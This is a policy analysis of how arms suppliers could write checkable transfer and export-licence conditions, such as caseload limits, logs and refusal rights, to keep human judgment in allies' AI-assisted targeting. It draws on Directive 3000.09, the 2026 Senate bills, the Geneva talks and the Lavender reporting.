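# Arms transfer conditions as a means of keeping human judgment in allied AI targeting

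## Arms transfers, AI targeting and the human decision to use force

An arms transfer is the sale, gift, loan or licensed export of weapons, military software, technical data or related services to another state. Suppliers usually attach terms, known as transfer conditions. A recipient may have to promise, for example, not to resell missiles, or to keep them under guard and let inspectors count them. As armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI) to find and strike targets, suppliers could also ask recipients to promise that a person in their forces will go on deciding when to use force, but it is far from clear that a supplier can make an ally keep that promise.

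The aim is to protect human judgment, meaning that a responsible person who is free to refuse makes an informed decision on whether to use force against a target. Any of these elements can be missing even when the others are present. An officer who approves a strike in seconds, without knowing why the software proposed it, has made a decision that is hardly informed. If superiors punish every refusal, the officer is not free to refuse.

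International humanitarian law already requires every army to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. An ally is bound by these duties regardless of the terms of the supply contract. States disagree about whether these rules are enough to govern weapons that pick their own targets.

### How military AI reaches an ally

In a government sale, the supplier state is the seller. In the US Foreign Military Sales program, the US government contracts with another government and writes its conditions into the contract. In a direct commercial sale, a company sells to the foreign buyer, and the government grants or refuses an export licence, to which it can attach limits. States also give weapons, training or the money to buy them as security assistance, and a donor that is unhappy with the result can withhold the next delivery much more easily than it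 can recall the last one.

Allies can also gain access to AI without a conventional shipment. Members of an alliance may share one system run by a common headquarters or agency, in which case no single member can set the terms alone. An ally's staff may also log in to software that runs on servers that the supplier government or a company controls. A supplier can cut off a hosted service within hours, which gives it strong leverage but also gives buyers a reason to avoid depending on one.

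In practice, armed forces combine these routes with systems they have built themselves. One example is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to a digital map that volunteers drew up in 2016 for soldiers in Donbas. Delta now takes in feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and allied intelligence, and it connects to a Polish artillery system. If a supplier attached a condition to one of those feeds, it would apply only to that input, while the choice of what to strike takes shape in Delta itself, which Ukraine built and no foreign state licensed.

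### Two kinds of AI targeting

An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting. People can intervene at several points. They decide beforehand what counts as a target and how confident the software must be before it proposes one. An analyst can check each proposal against other evidence, a commander can approve or reject it, and whoever controls the weapon may still be able to call off the attack. The software does not fire weapons, so every strike involves a person, but this does not guarantee that anyone considers the strike carefully.

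An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The human decisions therefore come earlier and are more general. A commander chooses whether to activate the weapon, in what area, for how long and against what class of object. If the design allows supervision, an operator can watch and stop an attack.

The best-known official attempt to draw these lines is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by what the operator does, with little regard to how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The standard example is a homing missile fired at a chosen ship. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but a person can intervene and end the engagement.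 Other autonomous weapons operate without that supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these three categories to the popular phrases "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", respectively.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels, and it rules out a general class such as a model of tank. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a difficult case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. A person selected the group, but it no longer exists, and the directive does not settle whether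 that selection still allows the drones to hunt for single tanks in the area that supposedly belonged to the formation.

Decision-support software poses a different problem, because the directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". It still covers some targeting software indirectly, since its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that cue targets to an operator or prioritise them, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. It is much less clear whether the directive covers a stand-alone program that sends ranked targets to a headquarters. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include any software that commands munitions and can select and engage targets without an operator, because it sees the decision to kill moving from the drone to that software.

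That is more a forecast than a description of current practice. CSIS itself reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage, and that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from end to end. For now, most of what an ally might receive is software that advises a person or a weapon that homes in on a target a person chose, so a transfer condition limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it.

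### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not include the phrase, and the omission is deliberate. Tan cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness on the grounds that the right level of judgment changes with the setting. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

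The Congressional Research Service interprets "judgment" as calling for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could meet that standard by studying an area, concluding that only enemy vehicles are in it and releasing an autonomous weapon there for an hour, without seeing any of the vehicles the weapon destroys.

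The directive's explicit requirements are mostly about engineering and procedure. Operators need an interface they can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear steps for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get more input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The main exemptions are for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming materiel. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

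The directive sets out a way to approve weapons that choose their own targets, rather than banning them. It does not require a human operator to always be in the loop, so an ally that adopted it word for word would not be promising that. Officials sometimes describe it otherwise. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop", which may be true of American practice.

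The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). An allied government would therefore have few public precedents to show what a term as vague as "appropriate" has meant in practice.

Many states and campaigners use a rival phrase, "meaningful human control", for the human role they want the law to require. So does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role under the laws of war. The phrase sounds stricter than "judgment" because "control" suggests power over the weapon and its effects rather than a state of mind beforehand, and "meaningful" seems to exclude an officer who clicks through a list. But it has no agreed definition either, so nobody can say with authority whether the commander in the example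 above has kept meaningful control.

Allies have added their own wordings, which The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares. British policy uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", and a companion document refers to meaningful human control exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. Two allies could sign a contract containing any of these phrases and interpret the phrase differently.

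The directive also binds only the US military. It routes foreign sales through existing technology-release procedures and places the duty to preserve human judgment on American commanders and designers. Another document would have to create the same duty for an ally.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

Even the American standard is now unsettled. On June 5, 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but no revised text had appeared by early December, and the January 2023 version remains the latest one known to the public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without releasing it. Under a 2023 law the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress of any change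 within 30 days and explain the reasons, but that notice would not necessarily be public.

The memorandum gives some hints about the direction of the revised directive. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and holds commanders accountable at every level. It does not mention human judgment, and it mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that competitors neglect it. Its closest reference to a human role is "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person who monitors and corrects a system is on the loop. If the revised directive relied on that definition, the standard that American officials bring to talks with allies would shift from a decision before each attack towards supervision during it. This is a guess from the wording, and the revision may well keep the 2023 phrase.

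The memorandum also sets terms for AI vendors, and a Senate committee approved provisions on autonomous weapons in the summer, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), worried by the haste, asked the Pentagon in a June letter how the new text would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons. He warned that an accident could lead to restrictions on US basing and overflight rights. The possibility of such restrictions gives allies leverage over the United States as a supplier, too.

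### What Geneva decided in November 2026

An international rule would make much of this less important, since a supplier could require an ally to obey the law. States have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols each restrict a particular type of weapon. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Jurist reported that an expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and that states will decide only afterward whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

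The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a binding protocol, and at least two objected to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

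*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on corridor conversations, but the outcome matches Jurist's account. The Swiss presidency called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC said it regretted it.

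The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks, without the objectors. It would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, probably would not join. A US-sponsored political declaration on responsible military AI had 58 endorsing states by late 2024, but it is voluntary. Even if the Geneva talks produced a binding protocol in 2028, it might not cover decision-support software, because the talks are about autonomous weapons.

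That leaves national policy, alliance standards and the terms on which states arm each other. Transfer conditions have the advantage of needing agreement from only one supplier and one recipient, while the Geneva talks needed it from 128 states. They can also specify a particular piece of software. But because they depend on a single supplier, they will be about as strict as that supplier wants, and the biggest supplier has just spent a week resisting a binding rule.

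### What a condition needs in order to work

A promise about human judgment changes an ally's behaviour only if five things hold.

1. The condition covers the item. A clause about autonomous weapons does not touch a program that ranks targets, and a clause about a missile does not touch the recipient's own software that decides where to send it.

2. The condition can be checked. There has to be some observable fact that differs between an ally that complies and one that does not. "Appropriate" judgment supplies no such fact by itself. A record of who approved each strike, when, and on what evidence might.

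3. The supplier detects a breach. A fact may be observable in principle and still stay out of sight. An inspector can count missiles in a store, but the traces of a hurried approval lie in logs that the recipient holds, often in the middle of a war.

4. The supplier responds. It armed the ally for a reason, and the reason does not go away when the ally misbehaves.

5. The response costs the recipient more than it gained by the breach.

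The last of these is harder to meet than it looks, because a recipient tempted to cheat will take into account the chance of escaping the penalty. Let *G* be what the recipient gains by dropping the human check, *C* the loss it would suffer from the supplier's response, *d* the chance of detection and *r* the chance that the supplier acts on a breach it detects. The condition deters a recipient who reasons this way only if *d* × *r* × *C* is greater than *G*. A supplier that catches half of all breaches and acts on half of those needs a penalty more than four times the gain. In a war that the ally believes it might lose, the gain from striking faster can be very large, and a penalty four times that size could lose the supplier its ally.

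## Writing human judgment as a condition that can be checked

The simplest clause a supplier could write is "a human approves every strike". Almost any ally would sign it, but an officer can satisfy it by spending a few seconds approving each target on a list. The clause does not specify what the officer must know before approving a strike, or whether the officer must be able to reject one.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

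The best-known example comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, a nonprofit outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender. The Israeli army used this AI system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Before the war, according to Fortune (2024), the army allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment had found the target to be a senior Hamas operative.

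According to Longreads' (2024) summary of the investigation, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to find out why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that the system made mistakes, and +972 put the error rate at 10%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives two examples: a person with the same name as a Hamas member, and someone who had merely inherited a phone number.

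A check of this kind would miss most of those errors. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 people and 100 of them are mistakes. Confirming that each target is male would remove any women among the 100, but not a man mistaken for a fighter because they share a name. The review would fail even if every officer used the 20 seconds carefully.

The account rests on six unnamed people in Israeli intelligence. The Guardian published its own report, but The Conversation notes that it drew on the same sources, so it does not independently confirm the account. Neither do the many later articles that repeat the figures. The six may also have described their own units accurately without knowing how the rest of the army worked. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Israeli military maintained that the software's output was only advisory and that humans still made the key targeting decisions.

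The military's statement and the sources' account can both be true. The sources described officers approving what Lavender proposed. An army that behaved this way could truthfully tell a supplier that a human had approved every strike, and the supplier could not claim a breach.

### Why reviewers go along with the software

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, explains how it can arise in targeting. An operator sees a recommendation without seeing how the software reached it or which data were missing, and a weak inference can look like a strong one on the screen. Some of this opacity is technical, but Human Rights Watch also attributes it to classification, proprietary secrets, poor documentation, lack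 of time and lack of training. A supplier can address several of these causes. If it sells an ally targeting software but withholds the workings as a trade secret, it helps to cause the automation bias that its own condition is meant to prevent.

Human Rights Watch argues from law and reported cases, with Lavender as its main example, and gives no figure for how often operators defer. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) adds that people who rely on software for long enough may lose the skill to notice its mistakes. The strength of these effects presumably depends on the software, the staff and the pressure they work under. A supplier that wants to know how an ally's reviewers behave would have to test them.

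The harm from deferring to the software also depends on how accurate it is. In early tests of Maven, the American targeting system, the software identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, while human analysts did so 84% of the time, according to Just Security. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30%. An analyst who deferred to it would have lost 24 percentage points of accuracy in ordinary conditions. Today's software is probably much better, but that makes review harder in one respect, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct nominations in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one.

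An ally may also fight in places where the supplier never tested the system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that performance can drop quickly outside the conditions a model was trained for, as when a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper also criticises labels such as "human-in-the-loop" for failing to describe what systems do in practice. An attack drone may switch between acting on human authorisation and acting on its own, depending on the mission, so the same label may not always describe it.

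### Terms that leave a record

A contract can require circumstances that allow an officer to think about a decision. Most of these leave records that an inspector can check, although the inspector cannot observe the thinking itself. The contract first has to define which software it covers, and a definition by function works better than one by type of weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply extra oversight to any system that depends on machine learning, carries the risks that come with it, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without a human overseer. That definition would include Lavender, even though Lavender does not itself fire weapons.

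The table turns the standard into seven terms. The numbers are illustrative, and a supplier and an ally would have to negotiate their own.

| Term | Sample clause | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Two named officers, both qualified on the system, approve each target separately | An approval without two names, or with a name missing from the list of qualified officers |
| Evidence | Each officer opens at least one recent source that the software did not use | An approval time earlier than the time the officer opened the file |
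| Caseload | No officer reviews more than 16 targets in an eight-hour shift | A higher count for any officer and shift |
| Refusal | Either officer can stop a nomination, and superiors may not penalise it | Almost no rejections, or reassignment of officers who reject often |
| Logs | The system records each nomination, software version, warning, file opened and decision, with times | Missing entries or gaps in the numbering |
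| Training | Officers requalify every six months on a test that includes false nominations | An approval by someone whose qualification has lapsed |
| Error rate | The parties test each software version in the region of use and suspend it above an agreed limit | No test on file, or continued use after a failed one |

The caseload limit is probably the easiest term to verify, since it takes only a count of decisions, names and shifts, which the ally can supply without revealing any intelligence. But the term needs to define a target carefully. If one approval can cover a list of 50 people, an officer can stay within the limit and still approve 800 people in a shift.

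Checking the same data again tends to repeat the same mistake, so the evidence clause requires a source that the software did not use. If the software picked a man because his phone number used to belong to someone else, his call records will seem to confirm the choice, but a recent photograph or a report from someone who knows him might not.

If the parties know the software's error rate, they can use the rejection rate to calculate the minimum share of nominations that reviewers wrongly approve. Let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong and *r* the share that reviewers reject. Even if every rejection is correct, at least *e* − *r* of all nominations are both wrong and approved. With the 10% error rate reported for Lavender and a rejection rate of 1%, reviewers would be approving at least 9 mistaken targets for every 100 nominations. An inspector who knows the error rate could calculate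 this from the total numbers of nominations and rejections, without opening any target files.

The calculation can show that review is bad, but not that it is good. Reviewers who reject 10% of nominations may be rejecting the wrong 10%, and an ally that knows about the calculation can tell its officers to reject more. A better test is to slip false nominations into the reviewers' queue and count how many they approve. If they catch all of 60 false nominations, the supplier can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20. The false nominations must have no route to a weapon, and the reviewers must not be able to tell them from real ones, which is hard to arrange during a war. The test is easier to run in exercises, but reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

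Logs should record the warnings an officer saw as well as the decision. During the opening phase of the 2026 US campaign against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error. According to reporting that Just Security cited in July, commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, though the Pentagon had not yet publicly completed its investigation. If a log recorded only the approval, such a strike would look like any other. How a supplier would get access to an ally's logs is a problem for end-use monitoring.

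An ally could meet all seven terms and still exercise poor judgment. An officer can open the right file, wait half an hour and approve the target without having read anything. But the terms do stop an ally from reducing the review to a formality just by hurrying, as it could under the simple clause. It would have to provide the staff and time anyway or falsify records, and falsifying records is a much clearer breach than a disagreement over what "appropriate" means.

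### The 2026 Senate proposals

American lawmakers have been trying to write similar rules for their own forces. Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of them into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Just Security traces the main provision, section 1647, to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly (2026) says the committee's bill also includes key provisions of Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act.

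Section 1647 would require "ultimate human responsibility" for any use of force to rest with the commander or operator. Under the bill, this means the person can "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", ensure that the system's use complies with US and international law, and "understand the operational context of the weapon system". The section would cover military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, so it is broader than Directive 3000.09. It would also sort systems into two risk tiers and set a required level of human judgment for each.

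This is more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it describes what a person is able to do, and the officers in the Lavender account were able to stop any strike on the list. They may also have understood the operational context while knowing nothing about why the software had chosen a particular man. A lawyer could argue that nobody can ensure compliance with the law in 20 seconds, and that is probably the best argument against such a review under section 1647. But others could dispute that argument, whereas counting cases would show whether a caseload limit had been met.

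The older phrase also remains in use. Arms Control Today quotes the committee's text as requiring personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The text also contains what Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes as essentially a ban on applying lethal force without such judgment, but the ban relies on the same phrase and so can be no clearer than it is.

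Several of the separate bills come closer to the terms in the table. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, covers weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and have operators assess whether the software's output complies with the law. Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records relating to targeting decisions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review. This is a sensible addition to any evidence clause because it directs attention to the cases most likely to be wrong.

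The committee's bill would have personnel trained to question, override or disengage a system's output. That would give officers the skill to refuse, but those who expect to lose their posts for refusing also need protection. Another bill, by Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills of the people who use it.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill has the clearest numerical standard. It would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but would let the defence secretary waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. The committee adopted the ban without the waiver, which made the ban stricter but apparently also removed the error-rate comparison. A supplier could make that comparison an ordinary condition of use, including for decision-support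 software.

None of the Senate bills limits how many targets a person may review or sets a minimum time for reviewing one. Just Security asks whether operators who must validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure can exercise independent judgment, and finds that the bills do not address the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations. The bills also give little guidance on which records would allow an investigator to reconstruct a decision. An ally's contract would have to go further than the Senate bills on the points where the Lavender account is most troubling.

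The House took a looser approach. Section 1524 of its bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, and add requirements for audits, traceability and human intervention, but it leaves the Pentagon to write those requirements. A separate House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which Representative Don Beyer introduced in July, again uses the word "appropriate" in calling for "appropriate levels of human command responsibility".

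All of these provisions concern the US military's own conduct. Just Security lists transfers of military AI among the issues lawmakers had not addressed, so even the strictest bill would not oblige an ally to do anything. However, Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) quotes a remark that Congress was responding to "a public and allied concern" about American exposure. A supplier that had accepted such rules at home could at least ask an ally to do the same.

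The section numbers and wording above come from the June and July drafts. The House Armed Services Committee released the final compromise bill on December 8, as Smith reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and anyone who borrows the language for a contract should first compare it with that text. One change concerns a House proposal to integrate American and Israeli defence technology more closely, including through "network integration" and "data fusion". Responsible Statecraft's *Bombshell* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, cited a Washington Post report that Congress was expected to drop it. The research title, which had contained the proposal, has no such section in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The proposal could have let American data feed Israeli targeting through a permanent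 connection, which would have made it harder to identify a particular delivery to which a condition could apply.

### Reviewing 17,000 targets in 40 days

The war with Iran shows roughly how many targets such terms would have to cover. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets struck by the United States and Israel in 40 days, an average of 425 a day. Airwars called this pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict".

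One person spending 20 seconds on each target could review a day's targets in about 2.4 hours. If two officers each spent 30 minutes on every target, the same day's work would take 425 person-hours, or about 53 eight-hour shifts. Covering those shifts every day would take about 75 officers working five days a week. These workload calculations do not show how anyone reviewed the strikes on Iran, how long the reviews took or how many of the targets came from AI.

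Seventy-five reviewers is not a large number for two air forces that can strike 425 targets a day, though finding that many people with the right training could be difficult. A small ally with few intelligence officers would find it harder to staff the reviews, but it would also strike fewer targets and so need proportionally fewer reviewers.

Reviewers are under the most pressure on peak days, which an average doesn't show. The United States alone reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If a team staffed for 425 targets a day had to review 1,000, each officer would have less than 13 minutes per target instead of 30. A force can prepare by reviewing fixed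 targets before a war starts, provided someone later checks that the intelligence is still current. In an unexpected war, it would have to bring in more reviewers, slow down or break the condition.

A caseload limit is useful even when the exact figure is debatable. An officer who spends 30 minutes on each target can review 16 in a shift, while one who spends 20 seconds can review 1,440. A limit of 30 or even 50 targets per shift would allow for disagreement about how long a proper review takes and still rule out the practice described in Gaza.

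### The cost in speed

Commanders object that fixed limits slow them down, and that delay gets people killed. A mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for ten minutes. If the review takes 30, the launcher fires and leaves, and its missile may kill civilians. US commanders say that AI tools let them act more quickly and decisively, and Just Security notes that the military tends to resist any restriction on the pace or scale of operations. Allies also want speed. In 2025, the British Army tested ASGARD in Estonia, a digital targeting system meant to cut the time needed to strike a target from hours or days to minutes.

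Human Rights Watch replies that an army cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. The law requires "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones. But an army that chooses a method of attack that leaves no time for checking is responsible for the lack of time. This argument is persuasive for a force that decides how many targets to strike on the first day of an air campaign, but less so for an ally under invasion, because the attacker sets much of the pace. Allies under invasion are also often the ones that most need weapons from abroad.

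Part of the objection also confuses labour with delay. The 53 shifts in the example measure labour. If both officers work at the same time, each target waits half an hour, and with enough officers the force still strikes 425 targets a day. Half an hour rarely matters for a depot or a headquarters building, but it does for the launcher. A rigid rule would probably collapse the first time an ally lost people to a target still under review.

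A workable condition would therefore need a faster approval process for fleeting targets. One qualified officer could approve such a strike with no minimum review time, as long as the system kept the full log and a second officer reviewed the case within a day or so. The contract would have to cap the share of strikes approved this way, because otherwise officers would soon treat every target as urgent. Human Rights Watch would still find this too permissive. It wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until stronger safeguards exist, though an ally at war is unlikely to agree to one.

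Nobody can say in advance whether 30 minutes is the right figure, but the logs could help by recording how many targets escaped before a strike was approved and how many nominations reviewers correctly rejected. If many launchers got away and longer reviews caught no more mistakes than shorter ones, the ally would have a good case for a lower figure.

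## Export licensing of AI targeting systems

The conditions on an export licence could include terms on caseload, logs and refusal. Suppose an American company has a program that finds armoured vehicles in drone video, ranks them and sends their coordinates to an artillery headquarters, and an ally's defence ministry wants to buy it. The company determines whether the program is on a control list. The ministry signs a statement of who will use it and for what. Officials from several departments review the application and can refuse it or approve it, with or without conditions. If they approve it, the company delivers the program, probably as a download, and keeps sending new versions for years.

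All of this depends on the program needing a licence in the first place, which is less obvious for software than for a missile.

### Which parts of a targeting system need a licence

The control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, are the de facto international standard. On the Arrangement's Munitions List, ML21 covers software and ML22 covers technology. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has analyzed how such controls apply to AI.

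Software needs a licence if the list describes it directly, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, including technical data such as plans, formulae and models. It needs a licence only if it is "required" for "achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of a listed item. A general textbook on optics would not meet that test, even if designers of missile seekers used it. Software and information in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt.

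Catch-all controls apply to unlisted items destined for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Software that an ally buys for its artillery normally fits neither description, so catch-all controls would add nothing for any of the four items in the table.

| Item | "Specially designed" or "required"? | In the public domain? | Licence needed for an ally? |
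|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm: a standard method for detecting objects in images | Almost never, because the same method finds tumours and potholes | Usually | No |
| Labelled target data: 50,000 drone images with each tank marked by model | Probably, if the labels give a listed system its ability to recognise targets | Not if the company keeps the images private | Probably, though states may differ |
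| Trained weights: the numbers a model has learned from those images | Yes, if the training fitted the model to a listed system, but rarely for a general image model | Only if the developer has published them | Depends on the training |
| Finished application: the program that ranks vehicles for the artillery | Yes, if the company wrote or adapted it for a listed military system | Almost never | Yes |

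It is hard to decide whether labelled data and trained weights need an export licence. SIPRI suggests looking for signs of intention at each stage of development. Raw footage reveals little about its purpose, but selecting images and labelling them so that a model can tell one tank from another makes the purpose easier to see. It is clearer still when arms makers label their own data or commission a private set, as many do. States differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", so the same weights might need a licence in one country and not in another.

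The finished application is a simpler case because ML21 explicitly lists some kinds of military software, including command and intelligence software. A program written for an army to rank targets would therefore probably need a licence, even if, like Lavender, it did not control a weapon.

An ally could avoid much of this by importing only the uncontrolled parts. It could take a published algorithm and a general image model, label its own drone footage and train a vehicle detector. The ally would then be building the targeting system on its own territory, so foreign officials would have nothing to license.

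### The closest American entries

The United States' own munitions list has an entry on drone swarms. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the entry covers flight control and vehicle management systems "with swarming capability". This means that the drones operate "autonomously (without human input)" to avoid collisions and fly in formation, and can adapt to a changing threat or, if armed, "coordinate targeting". Neighbouring entries cover fire control computers, and flight control systems that steer around threats without the pilot's help.

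The swarm entry makes the absence of human input one reason for requiring a licence, but it does not make any level of human input a condition for getting one. The entry also covers the systems that fly the drones, so the company's program, which runs at a headquarters, would have to come under a different entry, such as one for fire control equipment.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule also extended US export controls to the weights of AI models. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, says the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. The difference matters little to an exporter today. The rule was aimed at the most powerful models, and a program that recognises tanks does not need to be that powerful.

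### The buyer's statement and the licence conditions

An end-user statement names the recipient and the intended use, and usually includes a promise not to pass the item on. For this program, the ministry might write "artillery targeting by the army". That description would be true whether officers spent 30 minutes or 20 seconds on each target. American rules require the buyer to ask permission again before it changes the end use or transfers the item, but an army can stop checking its targets without doing either.

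The State Department licenses items on the munitions list, and the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration reviews the applications on the military's behalf. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review those applications. Officials at any of these agencies could propose a licence condition on human judgment.

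The condition would bind the exporter first, because the exporter holds the licence, so licensing suits conditions on the product. The government could allow the company to deliver only a version that requires two separate logins for each approval, keeps a log that the user cannot switch off, and recognises vehicles but not people. If the company shipped anything else, it would break the law in its own country, where it can be prosecuted.

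Only the ally's commanders can keep to a caseload limit, so the exporting government would need the ally's ministry to sign that term, either in the end-user statement or in a separate agreement. The government could ask the company to report breaches, but a company that hopes to sell the ministry the next version has a strong reason not to.

### Directive 3000.09 and the release of technology

If the ally buys from the US government instead, there is no commercial licence, and the Pentagon decides whether it can release the technology. Directive 3000.09 requires foreign sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through "existing technology security and foreign disclosure requirements and processes", and the under secretary of defense for policy approves the Pentagon's position on each sale. The same official is one of the three who must approve most autonomous weapons for American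 use, and so is well placed to ask how a buyer's officers would supervise one, though the directive's clause on foreign sales does not require it.

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of the manual for American government arms sales, is the main published guidance on technology transfer reviews. It gives their aims as preserving US military advantages, limiting harmful transfers and keeping weapons from proliferating or reaching terrorists. For sensitive technology, American military staff in the buyer's country can start the review before a formal request by answering 18 questions. The questions cover how neighbouring states would react, how the sale would affect the regional balance and whether foreign suppliers offer something comparable, but none concerns human judgment.

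A few of the manual's questions come close to covering target approval. The staff must describe the buyer's "operational intentions or plans" for the equipment, the training it needs, and whether it has the resources, including doctrine, to employ the system as intended. A diligent officer could discuss target approval under any of these headings. The staff must also say whether the buyer wants changes from the standard American configuration, and why. They would have to report an ally's request to remove the confirmation step before delivery, but not its ability to change the setting later. Some of the reviewers' instructions are not public and may require more than the manual does.

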